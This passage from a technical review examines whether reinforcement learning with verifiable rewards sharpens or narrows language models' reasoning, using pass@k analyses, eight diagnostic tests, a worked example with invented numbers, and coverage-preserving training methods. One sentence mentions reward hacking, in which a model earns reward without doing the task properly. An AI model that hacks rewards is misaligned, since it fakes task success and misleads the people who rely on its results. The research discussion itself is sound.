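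They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and let the model continue. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to detect the errors. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case with an error above a random case without one (0.5 is chance). When the error was adding 3, the AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, a range within the margin of error. Two other kinds of error gave similarly flat results.

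A flat result could just mean that the method is insensitive, so they also trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probes scored 0.93 at the token that states the final answer, but little better than chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RL changed the output but not the representation of reasoning errors.

The finding is narrower than the paper's title. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps of RL, so the study could not detect any earlier change, and accuracy rose only slightly after that. A model could also learn to choose better steps without changing how it represents an arithmetic error. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which Bangera and Gupta take as proof that the model already had the knowledge. Under Yue and colleagues' test, a rise would count as evidence of new ability. The evaluation had only 128 problems, so the rise amounts to about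 three problems, which is too few to support either interpretation.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports similar stability inside the network but concludes that the base model limits RL less strictly. RL kept relying on features the base model had already learned, so it improved performance on easy problems much more than on hard ones. Learning on hard problems could still extend the range of problems the model solved, though the model forgot how to solve some easier ones. Pass@k could rise on tasks unlike the training data, where the model forgot little, but in heavily trained areas forgetting outweighed the gains. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' account, in which losses hide gains, and it would explain why studies on different benchmarks reach opposite conclusions.

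### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of these experiments use models with at most 8 billion parameters. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released RL models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the reasoning models they started from. It splits each change in pass@1 on mathematics and physics problems into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering correctly more often, and solving problems that the other model failed in all eight attempts. The first two parts accounted for most of the gains. A person also checked a sample of apparently new reasoning steps from the RL models and found nine out of ten in the starting models' answers.

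Eight attempts are few for the third part, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight 66% of the time. Such a loose test should overstate the number of newly solved problems, which makes the result stronger. However, the measure subtracts the problems that only the starting model solved, so it can hide gains in the same way as average pass@k.

At the largest scale, *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters and tracked pass@1024 early in training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The paper proposes that RL first discovers ways of reasoning that pretraining had left dormant, and then makes the model use them consistently. The early rise contradicts the claim that RL never raises pass@k at large k. But under this explanation the ways of reasoning came from pretraining, so the rise still fits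 the view that RL brings out what the base model already contains.

Yue and colleagues thought that RL might do more than reweight existing abilities if a model could act in an environment over many turns. *KARL* (2026) tested this by training GLM 4.5 Air to search for information over several steps. After three rounds of RL, the better of the trained model's two attempts scored higher on average than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. The paper presents this as evidence of abilities that the starting model lacked.

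Reweighting could produce the same result. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, a model with a 5% success rate has a 56% chance of solving a task within 16 attempts, and raising the rate to 40% gives it a 64% chance within two. The crossings in Yang, discussed in an earlier section, appeared only between k = 25 and k = 74, so a lead over 16 attempts doesn't rule out a later crossing. *KARL* also reports that some prompts went from unsolved to solved during training, which is more direct evidence that RL did more than reweight. Giving the starting model several hundred more attempts at those prompts would help test whether it could already solve them.

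## Experiments that separate shaping from narrowing

Distribution shaping and mode narrowing should produce different results on each of the eight tests below. Each test can mislead in its own way, so a diagnosis requires several.

### Test 1: Compare with the base model's own correct answers

Researchers can approximate the filtered model by drawing many answers from the base model and keeping the ones the checker accepts. Under pure shaping, the tuned model's correct answers use each method in the same proportions as this set, while under narrowing, a few methods take a larger share. Splitting right and wrong answers, as in the Olmo 3 study, gives a version of this test that compares average distances instead of methods.

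A more direct version computes the probability of the same text under both models. Let a be the base model and π the tuned one, with correct masses A₁ and μ, and let the subscript R mean "given a right answer". For any correct answer y,

$$\log \frac{\pi(y)}{a(y)} = \log \frac{\mu}{A_1} + \log \frac{\pi_R(y)}{a_R(y)}$$

Under pure shaping, the last term is zero, so the probability of every correct answer increases by the same factor. Averaged over the base model's correct answers, the last term equals −KL(a_R ∥ π_R), the divergence most sensitive to lost methods. It is also sensitive to changes in wording. The formula requires plain sampling at temperature 1 without top-p.

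The test needs enough correct answers from the base model. If 2% of the model's samples are correct, collecting 50 correct answers takes about 2,500 samples, so in practice the test covers mostly easier problems. Two sets of answers from the same distribution also differ by chance, and splitting the base model's correct answers into two random halves shows how large that difference can be. If the checker grades only the final answer, the base model's correct answers include lucky guesses, so a tuned model that stops guessing can seem to have lost a method.

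Formal proofs avoid the guessing problem. Kruszewski and colleagues counted the commands and existing lemmas used in 256 Lean proof attempts per theorem. Across their models, more variety in commands and lemmas generally went with a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1. The count included failed attempts, so it doesn't isolate variety among correct proofs. Repeating it on verified proofs alone would isolate that variety.

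### Test 2: Count problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues give the starting model and the tuned model a fixed number of attempts at each problem, then group the problems by which model solves them at least once. A problem is kept if both models solve it, gained if only the tuned model does, and lost if only the starting model does. The fourth group contains problems that neither solves. Ideal shaping never lowers the total probability of correct answers to a problem, and narrowing lowers it only where the favoured method fails. If more problems are lost than chance would explain, that rules out ideal shaping but doesn't prove narrowing.

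Averages can hide this turnover. On one set of 50 language tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 12 before RL and 12 after, but it solved only 10 of them both times. The table gives totals for six models, most of which had been distilled or otherwise fine-tuned before this RL stage.

| Model after RL | Kept | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
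| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but for Phi-4 and OLMo 2 the difference could plausibly be due to chance. If training had changed no success rates, each problem solved only before or only after training would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split at least as uneven as the observed one would then occur about one time in three for Phi-4 and about one time in seven for OLMo 2. For the other four models, the probability is about 1% or less.

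Kruszewski and colleagues grouped theorems by how often a model proved them: easy (at least 80% of attempts), medium (20–80%) and hard (below 20%). GRPO without a KL penalty made many medium and hard theorems easy but left others unsolved. With a strong penalty, fewer theorems became easier and only three became unsolved.

Formatting errors can make the gains from training look larger than they are. On puzzles that ProRL had trained on, the starting model often wrote correct answers in a form the checker rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and the answer extraction so that these answers would be accepted. With very large samples, the opposite error becomes likely, and wrong answers are counted as correct. A checker that accepts one wrong answer in 5,000 will mark most unsolved problems as solved within 8,192 attempts.

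The result can also depend on when training stops. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RL may first narrow what a model can solve and then, with prolonged training, expand it. Wu and colleagues saw nearly the reverse in a 300-step run on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a set of olympiad problems, gains fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61. On two other benchmarks, net gains appeared partway through the run but disappeared by the end. Three hundred steps may be too few to reach the expansion phase, so it is worth counting gains and losses at several checkpoints.

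### Test 3: Measure variety at matched accuracy

As with the clusters of solutions discussed earlier, higher accuracy can itself raise the number of methods found. If the base model gives 10 correct answers and the tuned model gives 100, the two can be compared fairly by repeatedly drawing 10 of the 100 at random and averaging the number of methods in each draw. Pure shaping leaves this average equal to the base model's count, while narrowing lowers it.

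Matching average accuracy across a whole benchmark is weaker, because two models can have the same average but solve different problems. For example, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated each answer using both Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version. Their hybrid used the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. On 120 AIME problems, the hybrid's pass@1 was 19.0%. A mixture that took 92% of its answers entirely from the RL model and the rest from the base model also scored 19.0%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the mixture 61.5%, a difference of 6.0 points (95% interval 0.9 to 11.0).

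In 16 samples per problem, the hybrid gave an average of 8.8 different final answers and the RL model gave 8.0. Each problem has only one right final answer, so nearly all of this difference is among wrong ones. The comparison therefore has to exclude wrong answers as well as hold accuracy equal.

### Test 4: Match the entropy

If training has only sharpened each token choice, as a lower temperature would, raising the temperature should bring the missing methods back. If training has moved probability away from a particular method, raising the temperature mostly adds errors. Because a purely shaped model has no missing methods, this test only distinguishes narrowing that users can undo with a sampling setting from narrowing that they can't.

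Yue and colleagues found that matching the RL model's entropy to the base model's didn't close the gap in pass@k between them. Zhang and colleagues tried their RL model at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the original setting of 0.6 gave the highest pass@256.

"Matching the entropy" is ambiguous, though, because Wu and colleagues found that entropy can rise at one level and fall at another. They averaged five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 answers per problem:

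| Model | Token entropy before RL | After | Final-answer entropy before RL | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 | 0.52 | 1.30 | 0.66 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

For the first two models, matching the token entropy would require lowering the temperature, which would concentrate the final answers further. Length complicates the comparison too, because the entropy of a whole response depends on the number of tokens as well as the average entropy per token. ProRL's responses shrank from about 10,400 tokens to 6,500, so a rough total, average length times average entropy per token, fell from about 4,600 to 3,400 even though the entropy per token rose. Final-answer entropy has a different flaw, because it falls when errors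 disappear.

A usable version of the test involves sampling at several temperatures and measuring the variety among correct answers at each one, without trying to match a single entropy value.

### Test 5: Sharpen the base model without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked how much of the gain from RL one can get by favouring answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. Their target was the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, here α = 4, and rescales. This is the sharpening of whole answers described earlier, and it differs from lowering the temperature.

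Nobody can compute the rescaling factor over all possible answers, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. It accepts the rewrite y′ in place of the current text y with probability

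$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\; q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\; q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

4. After ten such attempts it adds the next block and repeats.

Here p is the base model's probability and q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. Including q corrects for some candidates being proposed more often than others. No step uses a checker. On average the procedure generated 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives single-answer accuracy. GRPO training used MATH problems.

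| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
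| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on code. But most of its 25-point gain in the first row came from the low temperature alone. Compared with low-temperature sampling, power sampling gained 5.8 points and GRPO gained 9.5. Power sampling's large lead over GRPO on the Phi model is also due in large part to a weak RL run, which barely improved the MATH-500 score and lowered the HumanEval score.

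If power sampling matches RL's accuracy, the accuracy gain didn't require information about which answers were right. If RL is much more accurate, either RL used that information or the sampler failed to reach its target distribution. Neither result shows how RL divided probability among the right answers.

Karan and Du also plotted how likely each system's answers were under the base model. GRPO's answers clustered at the highest likelihoods, while those from power sampling were more spread out. They interpret this clustering as a loss of diversity. But correct answers may be more likely than wrong ones, so the answers of a model that was shaped but not narrowed could cluster there too. Comparing GRPO's answers with the base model's correct answers would be more informative than comparing them with all of its answers.

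On MATH-500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. This is surprising because the target distribution makes unlikely answers much less likely. Ten rewrites per block may be too few to reach that target, which could explain why the samples keep some of the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues found that with Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling solved slightly fewer of the 500 problems in eight attempts than ordinary sampling did (400 versus 408).

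Their replication was generally less favourable to power sampling. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18–27% of the RL gain for three base models. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. The share of AIME responses that never reached an answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Power sampling favours likely text, so it can get stuck in loops, as greedy decoding can.

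The sampler may explain part of the failure. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks but allowed 8,192 tokens, so each block was 512 tokens long. Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more rewriting. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), gets better results by starting rewrites where the base model is uncertain instead of at random positions. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy to the original sampler 7 to 40 times faster, which makes more thorough tests practical.

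### Test 6: Sort correct answers into kept, lost and new

The scheme in Test 2 also applies to solution methods within one problem. A method is kept if both models' correct answers include it, lost if only the base model's do, and new if only the tuned model's do. Pure shaping loses no methods except by chance. Narrowing loses some even on problems that both models solve every time, where Test 2 can't detect the loss.

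However, shaping can make methods look new. Suppose the base model is right 5% of the time and uses some method in 2% of its correct answers. Each sample then has a 0.1% chance of using the method, and 256 samples miss it 77% of the time. If pure shaping raises accuracy to 90%, the chance per sample rises to 1.8%, and 256 samples include the method 99% of the time. It is worth scoring an example of a method under the base model before calling the method new.

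Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with reasoning traces from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 problems that the starting model solved but ProRL did not, the perplexity of R1's traces rose from 1.24 under the starting model to 1.39 under ProRL. On olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, it fell from 1.41 to 1.28. If the traces for the AIME problems are correct, the rise contradicts pure shaping, which never makes a correct answer less likely.

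The size of the change in perplexity is weak evidence about whether the model's methods changed. Over a 1,000-token trace, a rise from 1.24 to 1.39 makes the text about e^114 times less likely, and a change in writing style alone could account for all of it. Scoring several phrasings of each method under both models would help separate changes in method from changes in wording.

### Test 7: Train SFT and RL on the same correct answers

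To separate the effect of the training text from that of the method, an experimenter can save the correct rollouts from an RL run and use them for SFT on a fresh copy of the base model. If both models end up equally narrow, the text is enough to explain the result. If the RL model is narrower, the order of the updates, the penalties on wrong answers or the RL loss must have contributed to the extra narrowing. A second SFT run on the base model's own correct answers shows what training the same network toward the filtered model achieves.

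Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, came close to this design with Qwen2.5-3B-Base and German mathematics problems. On school word problems in ten languages, SFT on supplied solutions reached 46.3%, SFT on correct samples from the finished RL model reached 66.8%, and RL itself reached 71.5%. Changing the source of the SFT text therefore closed about four fifths of the accuracy gap between SFT and RL. The learning rate was 20 times higher for SFT than for RL, which could explain part of the remaining gap. They did not measure diversity in this comparison.

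Wu and colleagues measured coverage after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but matched only the base model and the dataset. On Minerva, with 256 attempts, SFT gained 28 problems and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. DAPO scored higher than SFT with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%). SFT learned from supplied solutions while DAPO had to find its own, so the difference may come from the extra information in those solutions.

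### Test 8: Use tasks whose valid answers are known

If a prompt has ten valid answers and an experimenter can list them all, the experimenter doesn't need a judge to decide which answers count as different. If the answers are also short, the experimenter can use the model's probabilities to calculate the total probability of the correct answers, the odds among them, and the three-part KL split without any sampling. Shaping multiplies all ten probabilities by the same factor. The task with the numbers 1 and 2 and the searches for valid causal graphs, both described earlier, are tests of this kind.

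Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, provide a good way to score these experiments, although they train models to match a stated distribution instead of rewarding correct answers. They measure total variation distance from the target, then subtract the distance a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. This correction matters because even a perfect sampler has an average distance of about 0.12 with ten equally likely answers and 100 draws.

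The baseline should be the base model's measured distribution, not the one the prompt asks for. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8% when told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. An experimenter who assumed that the model had followed the prompt before RL would wrongly attribute this error to RL.

Listing every answer is practical only for small tasks. A model that still produces all ten one-word answers may nevertheless lose solution methods in long proofs, where a method can be lost at many more steps.

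### What changes at the level of tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the next-token distributions of base and RL-trained models at each position. This measure averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. The divergence was close to zero at more than 80% of positions, and in some cases at more than 98%. SFT changed many more positions. RL methods with tighter limits on each update mostly changed predictions where the base model was already uncertain, while DAPO also overrode some confident predictions.

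Changing a few tokens can still greatly change the distribution over answers, because a single token can decide which method a solution uses. The hybrid of Zhang and colleagues used the RL model's token at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 on AIME (95% interval 77% to 109%). Its answers were almost twice as long as the base model's.

Every hybrid answer began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin that way recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements added 5.2 percentage points. Fixed rules that inserted "Wait" after certain patterns lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, so where a word appeared mattered as well as how often.

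With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%. The hybrid doesn't sample where it borrows a token, so its variety must come from the other 96% of positions, where it samples from the base model. This suggests that the RL model loses some coverage at positions where both models rank the same token first but the RL model gives it a higher probability, and that much of the accuracy gain doesn't depend on this loss. Zhang and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that lower diversity causes the coverage gap.

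### A worked diagnosis with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two models, X and Y, come from the same base model. Of 100 test problems, 80 yield to either method A or method B, and 20 yield only to B. The models choose their approach with these probabilities:

| Model and problems | A | B | Failing approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, all problems | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
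| X, where both methods work | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| X, where only B works | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Y, all problems | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Greedy decoding always picks A, so all three models score 80%. Average single-sample accuracy is 66% for the base model, 84% for X and 76% for Y. An experimenter who can't see the table has to work from samples.

In Test 1, on the 80 problems where both methods work, method B accounts for 40% of the base model's correct answers, 40% of X's and 1% of Y's. This already suggests narrowing in Y. In Test 2, with 64 attempts per problem, the base model and X solve every problem, while Y misses 10 or 11 of the 20 problems that need B.

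For Test 3, the experimenter takes eight correct answers to each of the same 80 problems. Each set of eight contains an average of 1.98 different methods for the base model and X, and 1.08 for Y. X and Y are equally accurate on these problems, so accuracy can't explain the difference between them. For Test 4, the experimenter raises Y's temperature to 1.5, which increases B from 1% to 4% but also increases the failing approach from 5% to 12%. Matching the base model's entropy at this choice would take a temperature of about 7.6, which would make the rest of the text incoherent.

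Test 5 sharpens the base model's distribution by raising its probabilities to the 4th power, treating each approach as a single answer. Accuracy rises to 77%, about the same as Y's, so Y's accuracy is no evidence that it learned which answers are right. But on the 20 problems that need B, sharpening cuts the success rate from 30% to 15%. X raised it to 42%, so X must have learned something that sharpening can't provide.

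Test 6 classifies solutions to the 80 shared problems by method, using 64 samples per problem. X still uses both methods on all 80, while Y no longer uses method B on about 42 problems that it still solves.

Test 7 fine-tunes the base model on every correct rollout from Y's training run. B is used in 12% of those rollouts and in 12% of the resulting model's correct answers, compared with 1% of Y's. Most of the narrowing was therefore already in the text generated during the run, and RL narrowed the final model further. Test 8 uses a prompt with ten valid answers that the base model gives equally often. The distance from an even split is 0.13 for 100 correct answers from X, close to the 0.12 expected from a perfect sampler. Y's distance is 0.85 because it gives one answer 95% of the time.

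X's change is mostly shaping, but not entirely, because X also uses the wrong method, A, slightly more often than before on the 20 problems that need B. Y's change is both shaping and narrowing. Y produces far fewer failing attempts on the 80 shared problems, but it has nearly stopped using B, so it can no longer solve about half of the 20 problems that need B within 64 attempts.

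## Training methods that try to keep coverage

Researchers can also test an explanation for narrowing by removing the suspected cause from training. If coverage (here, pass@k at large k) recovers, the explanation gains support. The test can mislead if the new method rewards rare answers directly, because that could raise coverage regardless of what had lowered it. It can also mislead if the new method changes the model less, because a barely trained model keeps the base model's coverage. Comparing models with the same pass@1 guards against the second problem.

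### Training toward the filtered model

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to reverse KL, so their method, α-DPG, lets them vary the divergence. It trains the model π toward the filtered model p*, using forward KL at α = 0, reverse KL as α approaches 1, and a blend in between. Each sampled answer y earns

$$R(y) = \min\left\{\left(\frac{p^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; M\right\}$$

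Wrong answers always earn −1, because p* gives them zero probability. A right answer earns more if the model uses it less than the filtered model would. Suppose the filtered model factors an equation with probability 0.75 and uses the quadratic formula with probability 0.25, while the current model's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, with 0.05 on a wrong answer. The rewards are then:

| α | Factoring | Formula | Wrong answer |
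|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | 4.00 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.13 | 2.34 | −1 |
| 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.07 | −1 |

At α = 0.96, both correct answers receive nearly the same reward, so training is close to ordinary RL with a right-or-wrong reward. At α = 0, training shifts probability from the overused method to the neglected one.

The ratio p*/π can be very large for a whole proof, and training was unstable when α was about 0.5 or less until Kruszewski and colleagues capped the reward at M = 10. With the cap, training no longer follows the exact gradient of the divergence. Computing p* also requires the total probability the base model gives to correct outputs, which they estimated from four rollouts per problem. A more accurate estimate from 128 samples had no clear advantage.

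### Changing the target or the penalty

GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target of KL-penalised RL, and their method, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), replaces it. For each good answer y, MARA refers to an anchor z, a good answer that the reference model already favours. The two answers become equally likely at the optimum if the reward for y is

$$r'(y) = r(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

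If the reference model gives one right answer 99 times the probability of another and β is 0.1, the rarer answer gets an extra reward of 0.1 × log 99, or 0.46. The reference model's probability for each answer then cancels out of the penalised objective, leaving a bonus for spreading probability evenly over good answers. The target distribution is even over texts rather than solution methods, so a method with 1,000 possible wordings would get 1,000 times the probability of a method with one.

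GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA made the outputs of language models and a molecule-design model more varied without reducing their quality. Because MARA rewards rare answers directly, this result doesn't prove that the original target caused the narrowing.

Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, keep the reward but replace the reverse-KL penalty with forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They estimate the penalty from samples drawn from the initial model. With forward KL, this amounts to adding some SFT on the initial model's answers, which they call rehearsal. A rare right answer that no longer appears in the rollouts can still appear in those samples, so the model can still train on it. On mathematics and database queries, pass@1 and pass@k improved, and the model forgot less on other tasks.

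*SAGE* (2026) is less optimistic about changing the KL penalty. It says that removing, weakening or replacing the penalty can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable, lowers pass@1 or leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. That judgement covers several different changes, so it doesn't refute the results of Li et al. α-DPG's need for a cap is one example of the instability.

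### Extra reward for unlikely right answers

On-policy training reinforces a correct answer more often when the model is more likely to produce it. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, call this "rank bias" and counter it by giving more reward to correct answers that the current model is unlikely to produce.

They tested the idea on a small two-layer network trained with GRPO for 200 steps. At the training difficulty, GRPO improved the network's success rate for every number of attempts up to 32. At a higher difficulty, pass@32 fell almost to chance, and GRPO had mainly reinforced answers that were already likely. The unlikeliness reward made reinforcement more even and raised pass@32 considerably. This supports the explanation, but the reward also increased the entropy of the network's output, so some of the gain may come from added randomness.

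### Training directly on pass@k

Training on pass@k multiplies each problem's gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), the factor derived earlier, where p is the model's success rate on that problem. At k = 16, this factor is 13.8 for p = 0.01 and 0.0005 for p = 0.5, so the harder problem gets about 28,000 times the weight.

Every correct answer to a problem gets this same multiplier, so pass@k training doesn't favour the rarer ones. Like Bayesian Boundary Gating, it shifts training toward problems the model rarely solves, which makes it a test of whether overtraining on solved problems causes the loss of coverage.

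Barakat and colleagues show that this shift can lower pass@1 when problems interfere with each other. Suppose a small update would raise the success rate p by 1 percentage point on each of nine problems where p = 0.5, and lower it by 0.04 points on a tenth where p = 0.01. The opposite update would lower average pass@1 by 0.9 points but raise average pass@16 by about 0.05 points, so training on pass@16 favours it.

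*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) turns the pass@k objective into a reward for each sample. If c of n answers are right, each right answer gets k/n, and each wrong one gets k/n times the pass@(k−1) estimated from the other n − 1 answers. With n = 16 and k = 8, right answers get 0.50, while wrong answers get 0.23 if one of the 16 is right and 0.47 if four are. The incentive to improve therefore fades quickly as more answers are right, because the gap between the two rewards shrinks.

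They trained two models for different values of k and tested them on MATH:

| Training objective | Gemma2-9B, pass@1 | Gemma2-9B, pass@16 | Llama3.1-8B, pass@1 | Llama3.1-8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 22.2% | 42.6% | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| pass@4 | 21.3% | 47.1% | 49.2% | 59.3% |
| pass@8 | 20.7% | 48.4% | 48.6% | 61.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 20.9% | 44.0% | 48.5% | 58.2% |

Training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by 1.6 and 2.5 points and raised pass@16 by 5.8 and 5.1 points. The entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in general, lowered pass@1 by about as much but raised pass@16 much less, so the benefit of pass@k training isn't just added randomness. Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing k during training often gives both strong pass@1 and higher pass@k.

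*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* similarly rewards a group of k answers if any of them is right. In GRPO, the total size of the advantages in a group is largest when half of the answers are right. Pass@k training moves this peak toward harder problems, which the paper gives as one reason for the improvement. It describes its experiments with other advantage functions as preliminary.

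### A comparison on the same theorems

Kruszewski and colleagues compared many of these RL methods on 200 Lean theorems, with all of them starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Each theorem accounts for half a percentage point of pass@256. The last column measures the variety of proof commands in both valid and failed proofs.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Command entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
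| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 2.84 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 |
| GRPO, unlikeliness reward | 67.7% | 86.0% | 2.13 |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 2.04 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 |

At a pass@1 of about 70%, α-DPG with α = 0.96 proved ten more theorems than GRPO. However, α = 0.97 gave 70.3% pass@1 and 81.5% pass@256, about the same as GRPO. The four runs with α from 0.96 to 0.99 averaged 70.1% pass@1 and 83.4% pass@256, or about five more theorems than GRPO. ReMax, another policy-gradient method, slightly exceeded that average pass@256 without any term for diversity. The gain from α-DPG at matched pass@1 is therefore modest and uncertain.

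At lower pass@1, α-DPG with α = 0.25 proved three more theorems than GRPO with a strong KL penalty. This small gap fits the earlier conclusion that the direction of the divergence is only part of the cause. A GRPO run with a weaker penalty, tuned to reach a pass@1 of 67–70%, would show whether the gap is also small in that range.

A mixture of existing models is another useful baseline. Taking half of the attempts from the starting model and half from the GRPO-trained model would give a pass@1 of 62.7%. With 256 attempts, the mixture should prove at least as many theorems, on average, as the starting model proves in 128. A new method in this range has to beat the mixture to justify the training.

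Compared with GRPO, the unlikeliness reward lowered pass@1 by 2.3 points and raised pass@256 by 5 points, matching α-DPG at α = 0.9. Pass@k training changed almost nothing. This may be because it gives very little weight to theorems the model already proves often, and the starting model had many of these, or because the run used half the learning rate of the others. The unlikeliness reward and Pass@k training also used 32 rollouts per theorem, while the other methods used four, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

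### Changing the SFT loss

Cross-entropy training keeps raising the probability of the recorded token until the alternatives have none left. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed an early remedy, called GEM, in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the recorded one. Cross-entropy lowers the scores of the other three, while the simplest version of GEM lowers only the top-ranked token's score and stops once the recorded token ranks first.

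The general version of the loss, like the one Klypa and Cherednichenko used to limit forgetting, fits a sharpened copy of the model to the data, so the model's own distribution ends up flatter than the data's. If the sharpening squares the token probabilities and rescales them, a 9-to-1 split in the data becomes a 3-to-1 split in the model. The loss flattens the distribution whether or not the less common token leads to a right answer, so it mainly preserves randomness.

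GEM matched cross-entropy on ordinary tasks for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With repeated sampling, it improved Llama-3.1-8B's results by 5 points in chat and 8 points in code generation. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) later compared the two methods by training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. GEM gave more varied wording than cross-entropy on the smaller model, but its average accuracy was lower on both. After SFT, it was 1.7 points lower on the smaller model and 2.4 points lower on the larger one. After further RL, the gaps were 3.0 and 0.5 points.

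Chen, Liu and Meng argue that variety is harmful where only one next token makes sense. Their loss discourages extreme probabilities for the token in the training data, but only where the two or three most likely tokens leave room for alternatives. After RL, average accuracy on the two models was 2.1 and 1.2 points higher than with cross-entropy. On the smaller model, applying the loss to somewhat more or fewer positions reduced the gain to 0.0 and 0.1 points, respectively, so the gain depends on careful tuning.

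*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of one possible cause of lost coverage. Some SFT methods give more weight to tokens that the current model already considers likely. As training raises these tokens' probabilities, their weights rise too, much like the feedback loop in RL. *PriFT* keeps the weighting rule but takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the pre-SFT model. This change alone raised pass@16 by 14.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

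A frozen copy that had already been partly fine-tuned worked less well in a separate test on medical questions, so the starting model's preferences matter as well as the fixed weights. The result explains narrowing in this weighted form of SFT. Ordinary SFT, which gives every token the same weight, showed a weaker version of the effect.

### Changing the SFT examples

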